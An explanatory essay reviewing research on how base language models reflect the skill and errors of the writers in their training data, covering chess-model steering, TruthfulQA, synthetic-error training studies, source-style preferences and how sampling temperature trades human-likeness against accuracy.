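A positive α moves the activations toward those typical of strong players' games, and a negative α moves them away. If α is too large, the model produces illegal moves or random characters, so Karvonen kept it small enough for more than 98% of moves to stay legal. The scores below come from games against the weakest Stockfish, with 5,000 games in each condition.

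| Model and opening | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After random openings, adding the vector multiplied the larger model's score by 2.6 and doubled the smaller model's. In normal games it added only 2.7 and 5.2 percentage points, respectively. Karvonen's explanation is that the average player in the training data has a rating of 1,690, which is already above the models' own level, so a low estimate of the players' skill doesn't limit the models' play in a normal game.

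In normal games, subtracting the vector took the larger model from 69.6% to 11.9%. So a shift in this one direction can cause a fall at least as large as the one after random openings, while the moves remain legal.

Skill also varies gradually in a different kind of chess model, which has a separate vector for each player's style. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) blended the vectors of 100 pairs of weak and strong players, and the model played at intermediate strengths when it used the blended vectors.

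### Weak players or unfamiliar positions?

Adding the skill vector recovered 50% of the score that the larger model had lost in games with random openings, and 46% of the score that the smaller model had lost. Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the rest was not recovered because the models generalise poorly to such games or because adding a vector is a crude way to bring out ability they have.

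A reader of Karvonen's work suggested a simpler cause, that twenty random moves may leave one side well ahead by luck. That would push any match toward 50–50. Luck can't explain the whole fall, because the larger model went far below 50%, but Karvonen still tested the idea by having Stockfish play itself at different levels, with 5,000 games per condition and a margin of error of about one point.

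| Match | No random moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

The stronger side kept its advantage, although it always played white, which may have helped. These matches show that random openings don't generally remove the stronger side's advantage. They are weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar positions, because Stockfish searches ahead and so depends much less on having seen similar positions.

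Separate evidence suggests that unfamiliar positions alone can weaken a chess network. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network only on the moves that Stockfish judged best, so it had no weak players to imitate. It also sees only the current board, so it can't infer a player's skill from earlier moves. In a tournament against five levels of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Against opponents on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because people also rely on familiar patterns and openings.

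Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, changed the history of a chess game while keeping the position the same. He gave chess puzzles to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which wasn't a pure base model because OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions. Each puzzle was written as the full list of moves that had led to the position. In a second version, the moves were legal but absurd, with players giving away their queens for nothing, and led to the same position. The model solved only half as many puzzles in the second version.

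The right answer was the same in both versions, so the position can't be the cause. Carlini thought the model might be adapting to apparently weak players, but noted that the strange moves might instead have introduced errors into its internal record of the board. A model that reads only moves has to reconstruct the position from them, and it may do this less accurately when the moves are bizarre. The same doubt applies to Chess-GPT. Testing the board probe on games with random openings would help settle it, but Karvonen reports only the skill probe's results for those games.

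Carlini also gives an example of a bad move that confusion is unlikely to explain. In the Bongcloud, a joke opening, White brings out the king on the second move, which is a terrible move. When Carlini's prompt contained this opening, the model replied by bringing out its own king, one of the worst moves available, although the position was only three moves old and easy to follow. Carlini guesses that people who face the Bongcloud usually aren't playing seriously and copy it. The grandmasters Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once did this against each other. The model may therefore have inferred a joke rather than a weak player. This is only one example, but it shows how predicting a game differs from trying to win it.

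The prompt in that example named Garry Kasparov and Carlsen as the players and gave them ratings of 2900 and 2800, but this didn't prevent the joke. *ChessGPT* (2023), which covers a different system from Karvonen's despite its name, reports that changing the Elo rating in the prompt also barely changed the quality of its base model's moves. Such labels help prediction only if the model has learned to connect them with how people play.

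A model that has learned that connection can play badly while still representing the relevant facts about the board. Maia-2 predicts human moves for a given rating. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at high ones. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 percentage points across rating settings.

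Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. Final layers retrained only on states from the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training with low-rating states. In a separate experiment, they amplified internal features related to the relevant concept, which raised accuracy to 42.7%. Amplifying random features as a control raised it only to 16.3%.

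Maia-2 is told the rating, whereas Chess-GPT has to infer it, and the study used only positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating setting. The study still makes "playing down" a more plausible explanation of Chess-GPT's behaviour. A low estimate of the players' skill probably accounts for a large part of the fall after random openings, since the skill vector reversed half of it, and unfamiliar positions may account for much of the rest.

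Further training can shift a model's play in a similar direction. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of Karvonen's larger model, each on the games of a different grandmaster. The original scored 54.1% against the weakest Stockfish and the copies scored between 57.8% and 65.6%, under rules where one illegal move lost the game. The extra games may have taught the copies better chess as well as making them expect stronger players, and this result can't separate the two effects.

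### Estimates of quality in ordinary text

Base models sometimes seem to perform below their ability. When someone asked GPT-3 how many bonks are in a quoit, it answered three, although it could object to nonsense questions if the prompt told it to reply "yo be real" to them. Critics took such answers as proof that it understood nothing. Karvonen argues in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that on the internet, a nonsense question is more likely to be followed by a nonsense answer than by an objection. Chat models now object without such a prompt because developers trained them to.

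These anecdotes don't show that a model has an internal estimate of the writer's competence. The most direct recent evidence comes from research on automatic essay grading. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined 25 base models with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters, using 75 answers from an English test for university students in Taiwan that trained raters had marked. Each model read an answer inside a grading prompt, and the researchers tested whether a linear probe could predict the human mark from the activations at the point where the model would write its own.

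R² measures how much of the variation in marks the probes' predictions explain on answers held out from training. At each model's best layer, R² averaged 0.77 for essays of about 214 words, 0.63 for emails of about 117 words and 0.43 for short answers of about 47 words. After correction for the number of layers tried, the probes beat chance in all 25 models for essays, in 22 for emails and in only 9 for short answers.

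A longer text gives more evidence about its writer, which would explain this pattern. But Huang and colleagues also had fewer short answers, and the raters marked them on a coarser scale. The probes may partly reflect simple features that correlate with good marks, such as length. Because the prompt asked for a grade, the study doesn't show that a model estimates quality when it is only continuing a text.

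Other work on essay scoring trains a separate probe on each attention head, the component of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Activations as Features* (2025) explains that this requires 1,024 probes for Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. With that many probes, some will look good by luck unless the researchers test them on new essays.

None of these essay studies closely matches Karvonen's steering experiment in chess. Huang and colleagues steered their models but measured the grades the models gave, not the quality of the models' own writing. A closer equivalent would be to give a base model a badly written page, steer it toward the activations typical of good writing, and count the mistakes in its continuation. Until such tests succeed, the chess result supports only a limited conclusion about prose. Next-token training can produce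 an estimate of skill that affects the output, and large models contain information about writing quality that they could use in this way.

Skill in prose is also less uniform than skill in chess. A single rating summarises a chess player fairly well, but someone who spells badly may argue well, and a polished article may repeat a false belief. An ideal predictor would estimate spelling, reasoning and factual accuracy separately, so a typo would raise the chance of another typo much more than the chance of a factual mistake.

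Huang and colleagues found some evidence that base models represent different kinds of weakness in writing partly separately. They had a language model rewrite 26 high-scoring answers to make them worse in one respect at a time, then compared the resulting changes in activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the changes for worse grammar and worse vocabulary had a similarity of 0.49, while those for worse grammar and less relevant arguments had a similarity of −0.10. But the base models' grades responded to all these weaknesses in much the same way. When an answer had bad grammar, steering along the direction for grammar changed its grade hardly more than steering along a direction for some other quality.

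## Correct and false answers that compete in the training text

Training text often contains both the correct answer to a question and a popular wrong one. An ideal predictor would give each answer a probability that matches how often it appears, but real networks might favor the correct one, for instance because correct answers follow rules that are easier to learn than scattered mistakes. Researchers have tested for this bias with questions about common misconceptions and with artificial training text in which they control how often each answer appears.

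### Falsehoods that people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished two reasons a language model may give a false answer. One is that it hasn't learned its training text well enough. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14,812, although the product is 152,643, and few people had probably written that mistake before. The other is that the false answer is likely in the training text. They called such an answer an imitative falsehood. As models get better at prediction, mistakes of the first kind should become rarer and imitative falsehoods more common.

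TruthfulQA tests for imitative falsehoods with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. Of these, 437 were chosen by testing questions on GPT-3 and dropping ones it consistently got right. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, and a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. The model's answers were both truthful and informative on 21% of questions, compared with 87% for the person.

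The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but no misconception. This supports the imitation explanation over the possibility that the questions exploited some other weakness, such as trouble with unusual phrasing.

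That trend has since ended. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report that scores in recent models seem to rise with size, even among base models, but they are unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers. They also released a version with one true and one false answer per question. They estimate that the chat model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to human level on this version.

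Scores on the multiple-choice versions are hard to interpret, though. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without access to the questions. For the two-answer version, *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) built a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and how many negations and hedges it contains. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. The paper reports that this was higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026. Negation helped most, since 25% of the true answers open with a negation and only 6% of the false ones do. Leaked answers are another concern. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the benchmark has contaminated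 training data.

None of this proves that current models rely on shortcuts. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models scored higher with two answers than with the original five or six, which would be unexpected if the extra wrong answers had been giving away the right one. When Namjoo and colleagues cut the benchmark from 790 pairs to 476 to remove most of the surface cues, the ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.915).

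Even with perfect scoring, TruthfulQA couldn't show whether next-token training favours truth, because it doesn't measure how often each answer occurs in a model's training text. A model may answer correctly because the correct answer occurred there more often than the false ones.

### Scattered errors and one consistent error

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed that uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial text. The main corpora contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appears twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

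In one corpus, each wrong solution has a random mistake, like a slip that differs from one writer to the next. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other corpus, a single false rule applies to every problem of a given type, like a misconception that everyone shares, so a(b + c) always becomes ab + c.

Krestnikov shows that a common test, comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution, is biased when the error can take several forms. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct, and a model matches the training frequencies but can't predict which of N possible errors will appear. It gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.5/N to each error. With 12 possible errors, each gets about 0.04. The correct solution is then 12 times as probable as any single error, although the model gives correct and wrong solutions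 the same total probability.

Krestnikov's remedy is to list every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and add up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)]

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, whatever N is. The table compares this measure with the two biased ones. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the correct solution has the higher average log probability per token. Each figure is an average over four training runs.

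| Parameters | Correct solution's share, against all possible random errors | Share against only the random error in the corpus | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share against the consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

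In the largest model, the correct solution gets 59.0% of the probability, 9 points more than frequency matching would give. Comparing the correct solution with only the error in the corpus makes this excess look three times as large, and using pair accuracy makes it look four times as large. In the smaller models, these two biased measures show a strong preference for the truth, but the corrected measure shows none.

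Small models spread probability over many strings that never occurred in training, and the sum counts all of it as false, so their low figures don't mean that they preferred false answers. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on a related corpus with no errors, where the correct share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. On a second corpus, in which no problem had both a correct and a wrong solution, the preference for correct answers appeared at a smaller size, 12 million parameters, and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

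The correct solution had no advantage at any size over the solution produced by the consistent false rule. This result needs no correction for splitting, because the rule allows only one wrong solution per problem. The figures fall slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. On problems where the lengths matched, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

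When correct and wrong solutions are equally common, the loss is lowest at a 50% share, whether or not the model can predict the particular error, so the 9-point lean raises the loss. But moving from 50% to 59% adds only about 0.016 nats to the average loss on a whole solution, so training exerts very little pressure to remove the lean once the network has acquired it. Because the objective favors neither answer, the preference has to come from how networks learn.

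### Frequency and the most likely answer

When the false rule is more common than the correct one, the model follows the majority. Krestnikov varied the mix with models of 3.5 million parameters. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the models gave it the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90% of pairs. (A perfect frequency matcher would favour the majority answer in every pair, so these figures don't mean that the models exaggerated the majority.)

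When errors are random, a model can usually rank the correct solution above any single error, even if most of the solutions in its training data are wrong. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on one correct solution and four different random errors per problem. Matching the training frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but it received 36.1%, or 31.4% on problems where the solutions had equal lengths. Most of the probability was split among the errors, and the correct solution was more probable in 76% of comparisons with a single error.

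Krestnikov also had the 86-million-parameter models generate solutions to problems by always choosing the most likely next token. Those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained on the consistent rule solved 35.5%. Pair accuracy therefore overstates how much probability the correct answer has, but it still helps show which answer ranks first. Sampling at a low temperature favors high-ranking tokens, so it can remove many scattered errors, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that everyone makes in the same way.

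Outside these controlled corpora, raw word frequency can be a poor guide to what a model will answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, with favourites such as Everest, oak and hammer. In only 14 categories, the models' favourite was also the answer whose word is most common in general use. The favourites averaged 63% of the answers, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen in proportion to word frequency. This doesn't refute frequency matching in base models, because many of the 105 had further training, and how common the word "oak" is overall differs from how often people write it when asked to name a tree.

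### The explanation that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of Krestnikov's paper explained the preference for correct answers by compression. A model can store correct solutions compactly, as the rules of arithmetic, but has to memorise random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is about as compact as the true one, which would explain why models don't favour the true rule over it. If this is right, the more information a false system takes to describe, the less probability a model should give it relative to the truth.

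Two experiments seemed to confirm the prediction, but in one of them the apparent preference for truth came entirely from splitting the errors among different false rules. Each problem type had several false rules, and a random draw decided which one applied to each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47.0% with one rule to 79.1% with two and 90.1% with ten. But the correct solution's share against all the possible errors was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

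The other experiment used one deterministic false rule, which added an offset to the first product in a problem. The experiment lengthened the rule by enlarging its table of offsets from 1 entry to 4, 16 and 64. In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% with 1 entry to 71.8% with 64. Its share against all the errors the rule could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hadn't learned the table spread its probability over the entries, which raised the correct solution's share against the single error.

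Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false system's description, and now treats compression as an interpretation that the experiments don't measure. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference exists at every size and that the correct solution does worse than chance against a consistent false rule.

The second experiment also produced an exception. With a table of one entry, the false rule adds the same number to the first product every time, so the error is completely consistent. Yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at all four model sizes, with 62.6% in the smallest models and 55.6% in the largest, so consistency alone evidently doesn't guarantee that a false rule will get half of the probability. This rule corrupts one multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation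 for why that should matter.

### When the model can predict the error

In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the same list of possible errors, about 17.5 per problem, and changed only the method of choosing among them. In the "learnable" version, a digit visible in the problem selects one of ten offsets. For instance, if 7 selects an offset of 3, every problem with a 7 in that place has a product that is 3 too high. A model can learn this lookup, but it can't predict which error will appear when the errors are random.

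These models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and Krestnikov tested them on problems absent from their training data. The table gives the correct solution's share against all the listed errors, only for problems whose solutions are equally long. Frequency matching gives 50%, or at most 51.3% after a small correction.

| Errors in the training text | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
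|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one visible digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The pattern held across a sevenfold range of model sizes, although the three largest sizes had only two training runs per condition. When the choice of error depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, the models never learned the rule, and the share was above 53%, similar to the share with random errors.

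At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the error that the digit selects. Its share falls below 50% only when the comparison includes the other errors on the list, so the results don't show that the models preferred the predictable error to the truth. The models may have shifted toward the false system or become less sure of the right answer, and Krestnikov's saved results aren't enough to tell which. The corpora also contained different problems, so some models may have learned the arithmetic better than others.

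The preference may also depend on the network's design. The models in this table follow the design of Qwen3, a recent family of open models. A model of almost the same size built like the older GPT-2 reached only 51.2% against random errors, too close to 50% to count as a clear preference.

Ordinary prose is harder to test because nobody can list every possible false sentence. Krestnikov replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. When one mapping applied throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan", models gave the original paragraph the better score in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, which again shows no preference for the truth. Random replacements produced no usable figure because there were too many alternatives. Even paragraphs with one name to replace had about 2,800, and a model trained on unaltered text gave the true name only 5.6% of the summed probability. The evidence that models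 modestly favor correct answers over scattered errors thus comes from mathematics problems and from models far smaller than commercial ones. The finding that shared errors usually persist has somewhat broader support.

### How style can decide between conflicting claims

Krestnikov gave correct and wrong solutions the same format, so the training text contained no clues about which writers were reliable. Real documents contain many such clues. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model learns more from some kinds of text than from others when the texts contradict each other.

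They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. One set appeared in five biographies in one style, such as newspaper reports, and the other in five biographies in another style, such as novels. They then trained an existing model, LLaMA2-7B, on all the biographies with the usual next-token objective, and compared the probabilities it assigned to plain statements of each fact's two versions. Each version has only one value, so the comparison isn't biased by probability being split among several answers.

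The newspaper version had the higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% of comparisons with social media. Scientific reports had a similar advantage, and newspapers and scientific reports were about equal. The version in correctly spelled biographies had the higher probability in 59.5% of comparisons with misspelled ones. Results varied widely between facts. The figure for correct spelling was 74.5% for dates of birth but only 48.1% for university subjects.

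The model might have recalled the version whose style was closest to the test statement. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, and the model still preferred newspapers to novels, by 64.8% to 35.2%. Three other models, two of them Chinese, showed preferences in the same direction, although in one the preference based on spelling was only 53.3%. Larger Pythia models preferred newspapers to social media more strongly than smaller ones did. If this holds in pretraining, it could be one reason why larger base models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA, but nobody has shown that.

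Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features mark text that agrees with the rest of the corpus, and then learn more readily from text with those features. To test this, they put the name of an invented newspaper at the start of each biography. They also added neutral biographies of some people, and varied how often these agreed with each of two groups of newspapers. For the remaining people, the two groups contradicted each other and nothing else in the data showed which was right. The model showed almost no preference between the groups' claims about these people when the neutral biographies had supported both groups equally. When they had favoured one group, the model gave that group's claims the higher probability more often.

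The same method also changed preferences that the model already had. Equal support for newspapers and novels erased its preference for newspapers, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it. So the model's preference depended on agreement with other text, and formality mattered because formal text usually agrees with other text. Such agreement is often a good sign of truth, but it fails when most sources repeat the same misconception.

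These results come from additional training on invented biographies. Li and colleagues could not afford to repeat the test in pretraining, and they warn that the results may not carry over to real documents. Even so, the spelling result suggests that poor spelling can lead models to give a text's factual claims less weight, at least for some kinds of fact. An ideal predictor would estimate spelling and factual reliability separately.

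### Truthful personas

A model could also use such clues while answering. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) extend source inference from single sources to groups of sources. No single source is right about everything, but sources that tend to be accurate may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call such a group a persona. If the context suggests that a source belongs to a truthful persona, the model can favour true answers even on a subject where it has seen nothing from that source.

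They tested this idea with Alpaca, a model further trained to follow instructions. A linear probe on Alpaca's activations after a TruthfulQA question, before the model had written any of the answer, could predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which combines how many cases it catches with how often its positive predictions are right, peaked at about 65%. This was better than chance but far from reliable.

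In a second test, they trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39.0% of its answers truthful before this training and 74.4% afterwards. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 9.8%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions.

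Joshi and colleagues interpret this as a switch between personas that the model already had. They partly acknowledge a simpler possibility, that the model learned to begin with "No" because this is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. A model can learn that without any general notion of truth. Results on a separate set of misconceptions leave both explanations open. Human judges rated 54.2% of the answers truthful before training and 59.4% after training on true answers, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 30.7%, so some effect of training did carry over to the new questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) gives another reason for caution, concluding that the internal features that separate true from false statements rely on superficial resemblance.

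Joshi and colleagues ran a cleaner test on an artificial corpus of equations from several imaginary writers, each with a label. Every operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, and the writers differed in how often they used the true meaning. In one version, some writers were accurate on all the operators, which made them a recognisable group. In the other, each writer was accurate on a different selection of operators.

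The researchers then had a small transformer continue equations by writers whose use of one operator was missing from its training data. When the data contained a recognisable group, the model predicted true answers from a writer who had been accurate elsewhere and false ones from a writer who had been inaccurate. Without such a group, there was no clear pattern, and the model even predicted false answers from the most accurate writer. Both versions of the data showed the true meaning of every operator, but nothing in the second connected the true answers to one another.

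Probing also showed that the network represented both answers at once. A probe reading its activations just before the answer could identify the true answer at least 91% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whether or not the writer was accurate. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation never exceeded 48% accuracy. This resembles the chess network that found the best move internally but played the blunder typical of a weak player. The task was easier than predicting real text because each writer was labeled and the true and false meanings were equally easy to compute.

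If large models work in a similar way, later training could make them more truthful by changing which answer they give, without teaching them new facts. Evans and colleagues report that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability on TruthfulQA, which is consistent with this account. But chat training could also produce this gap mainly by teaching models the hedged and negative phrasing that many of the benchmark's true answers use.

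## How sampling trades human-likeness against error

A base model outputs probabilities, and a separate step called sampling, or decoding, turns them into text by picking one token at a time. The rule for picking tokens affects how many of the mistakes in the training text reappear in the output.

### Temperature

The simplest rule is to draw each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. If a model matched its training text perfectly, this would produce documents statistically indistinguishable from new ones by the same writers, with just as many misspellings and false claims. Most systems let developers adjust the probabilities first, using a setting called the temperature, T:

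q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ_y q(y)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all tokens and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the formula squares every probability before rescaling, so a token that was five times as likely as another becomes 25 times as likely. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

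Suppose a chess model gives the best move a probability of 50% and each of five blunders 10%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The squares are 0.25 for the best move and 0.01 for each blunder, so the best move's probability rises to 0.25/0.30, or 83%. In another position, 55% of players choose the same wrong move and 45% find the right one. If the model matches these frequencies, the squares are 0.3025 and 0.2025, and the right move's probability falls to 40%.

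| Temperature | Right move when errors are scattered | Right move when most players share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37% | 47% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature works like a vote among the writers of the training text, so it can't correct a false rule that most of them share. The vote also counts tokens rather than meanings. Suppose 55% of documents answer a question correctly, split equally among five phrasings that start with different tokens, and 45% give the same wrong answer in identical words. The first token of each correct phrasing gets only 11% of the probability, so greedy decoding gives the wrong answer even though most documents have the right one.

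The formula also treats rare mistakes and rare but correct words alike. If writers misspell a word 1% of the time, always in the same way, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the misspelling to about one in 10,000. If they write "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20%, the same setting reduces "large" to 6%. The output has fewer errors but less variety than human writing.

### Chess models that outplay the people they imitate

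A model sampled at a low temperature can outperform everyone whose work it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the text of Lichess games, using only games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The text contained the moves and results but no ratings. They then rated each model from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

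At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took positions from 100 games by the model with the lowest cap and compared the moves it would choose at different temperatures. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1, 25.1% at 0.75 and 29.6% at 0.001. Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but the gain was uneven, exceeding five percentage points in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for most of a game and then making one serious blunder.

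Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model can't beat its best source at a temperature of 1. They imagine k experts who are all equally likely to supply the answer to any given question. The ideal predictor f̄ gives each answer its average probability across the experts. Its expected score R is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them:

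R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities, so this limit no longer applies. The paper shows that sampling at every sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if and only if greedy decoding does.

For example, suppose two players each always find the best move in a different half of all chess positions, and choose at random among ten moves, including the best one, in the other half. Each player finds the best move 55% of the time. Averaged over the two players, the best move in any position has a probability of 55% and each of the nine others has 5%, so a model that learns this average and samples from it also finds the best move 55% of the time. The same model finds it 93% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and always with greedy decoding.

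This works only if the players' mistakes differ. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, Zhang and colleagues found that players' choices varied most in the games below 1000 and least in the games below 1500. They suggest that this is why the third model didn't exceed its cap. Three models are weak evidence for that explanation, though. A network of this size may be unable to play much above 1500 whatever games it learns from. The larger of Karvonen's networks was the same size, and it also played below the average level of its training games.

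Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also helped outside chess. Language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters gave better answers to questions about Wikipedia passages as the temperature fell. They caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find.

### Combining what different writers know

Voting is one of three ways to exceed the sources that Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They call it skill denoising, and they call the other two skill selection and skill generalization. To test all three, they made up facts about fictional people and places and trained existing language models on paragraphs about them. Simulated writers, each with some true and some false beliefs about these facts, produced the paragraphs.

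In the denoising test, every writer knew the same share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. Even when that share was only 20%, GPT-2 trained on 100 writers answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. About 20 of the 100 writers agreed on the truth about any one fact, while the other 80 were split among many wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to a single writer's.

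Skill selection happens when people write more about subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 40% of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. Each is right 65% of the time across the two subjects. If the lawyer writes nine-tenths of the text about law and the doctor nine-tenths of the text about medicine, 85% of the statements on each subject are true. A model that matches these frequencies would be more accurate across the two subjects than either writer, even at a temperature of 1. The proof in *Transcendence* doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

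In the simulation, models reached near-perfect accuracy with enough specialised writers, even when each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. The result is weaker evidence about such misconceptions, because the paper describes replacing facts with false ones but doesn't describe writers sharing the same errors.

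Skill generalization means answering a question that no single writer could. For example, if one writer knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born, a model could combine the two facts to say where the film's director was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names occur together. More varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Low temperatures alone can't produce this kind of gain, because the right answer must already be among the model's likely answers.

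### When the likeliest text stops looking human

Low temperatures suit questions with one right answer, but in longer passages they can produce text that no person would write. Suppose a writer uses the most predictable word 60% of the time. A typical 100-word passage by this writer has about 40 less predictable words. The single most likely passage uses the most predictable word every time, yet the chance of the writer producing it is less than one in 10²².

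Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured this problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages using several decoding methods, including beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at once to find one with a high total probability. They computed the perplexity of each continuation under GPT-2 and checked how often the text got stuck repeating a phrase.

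| Source of the continuation | Perplexity | Stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 74% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 29% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

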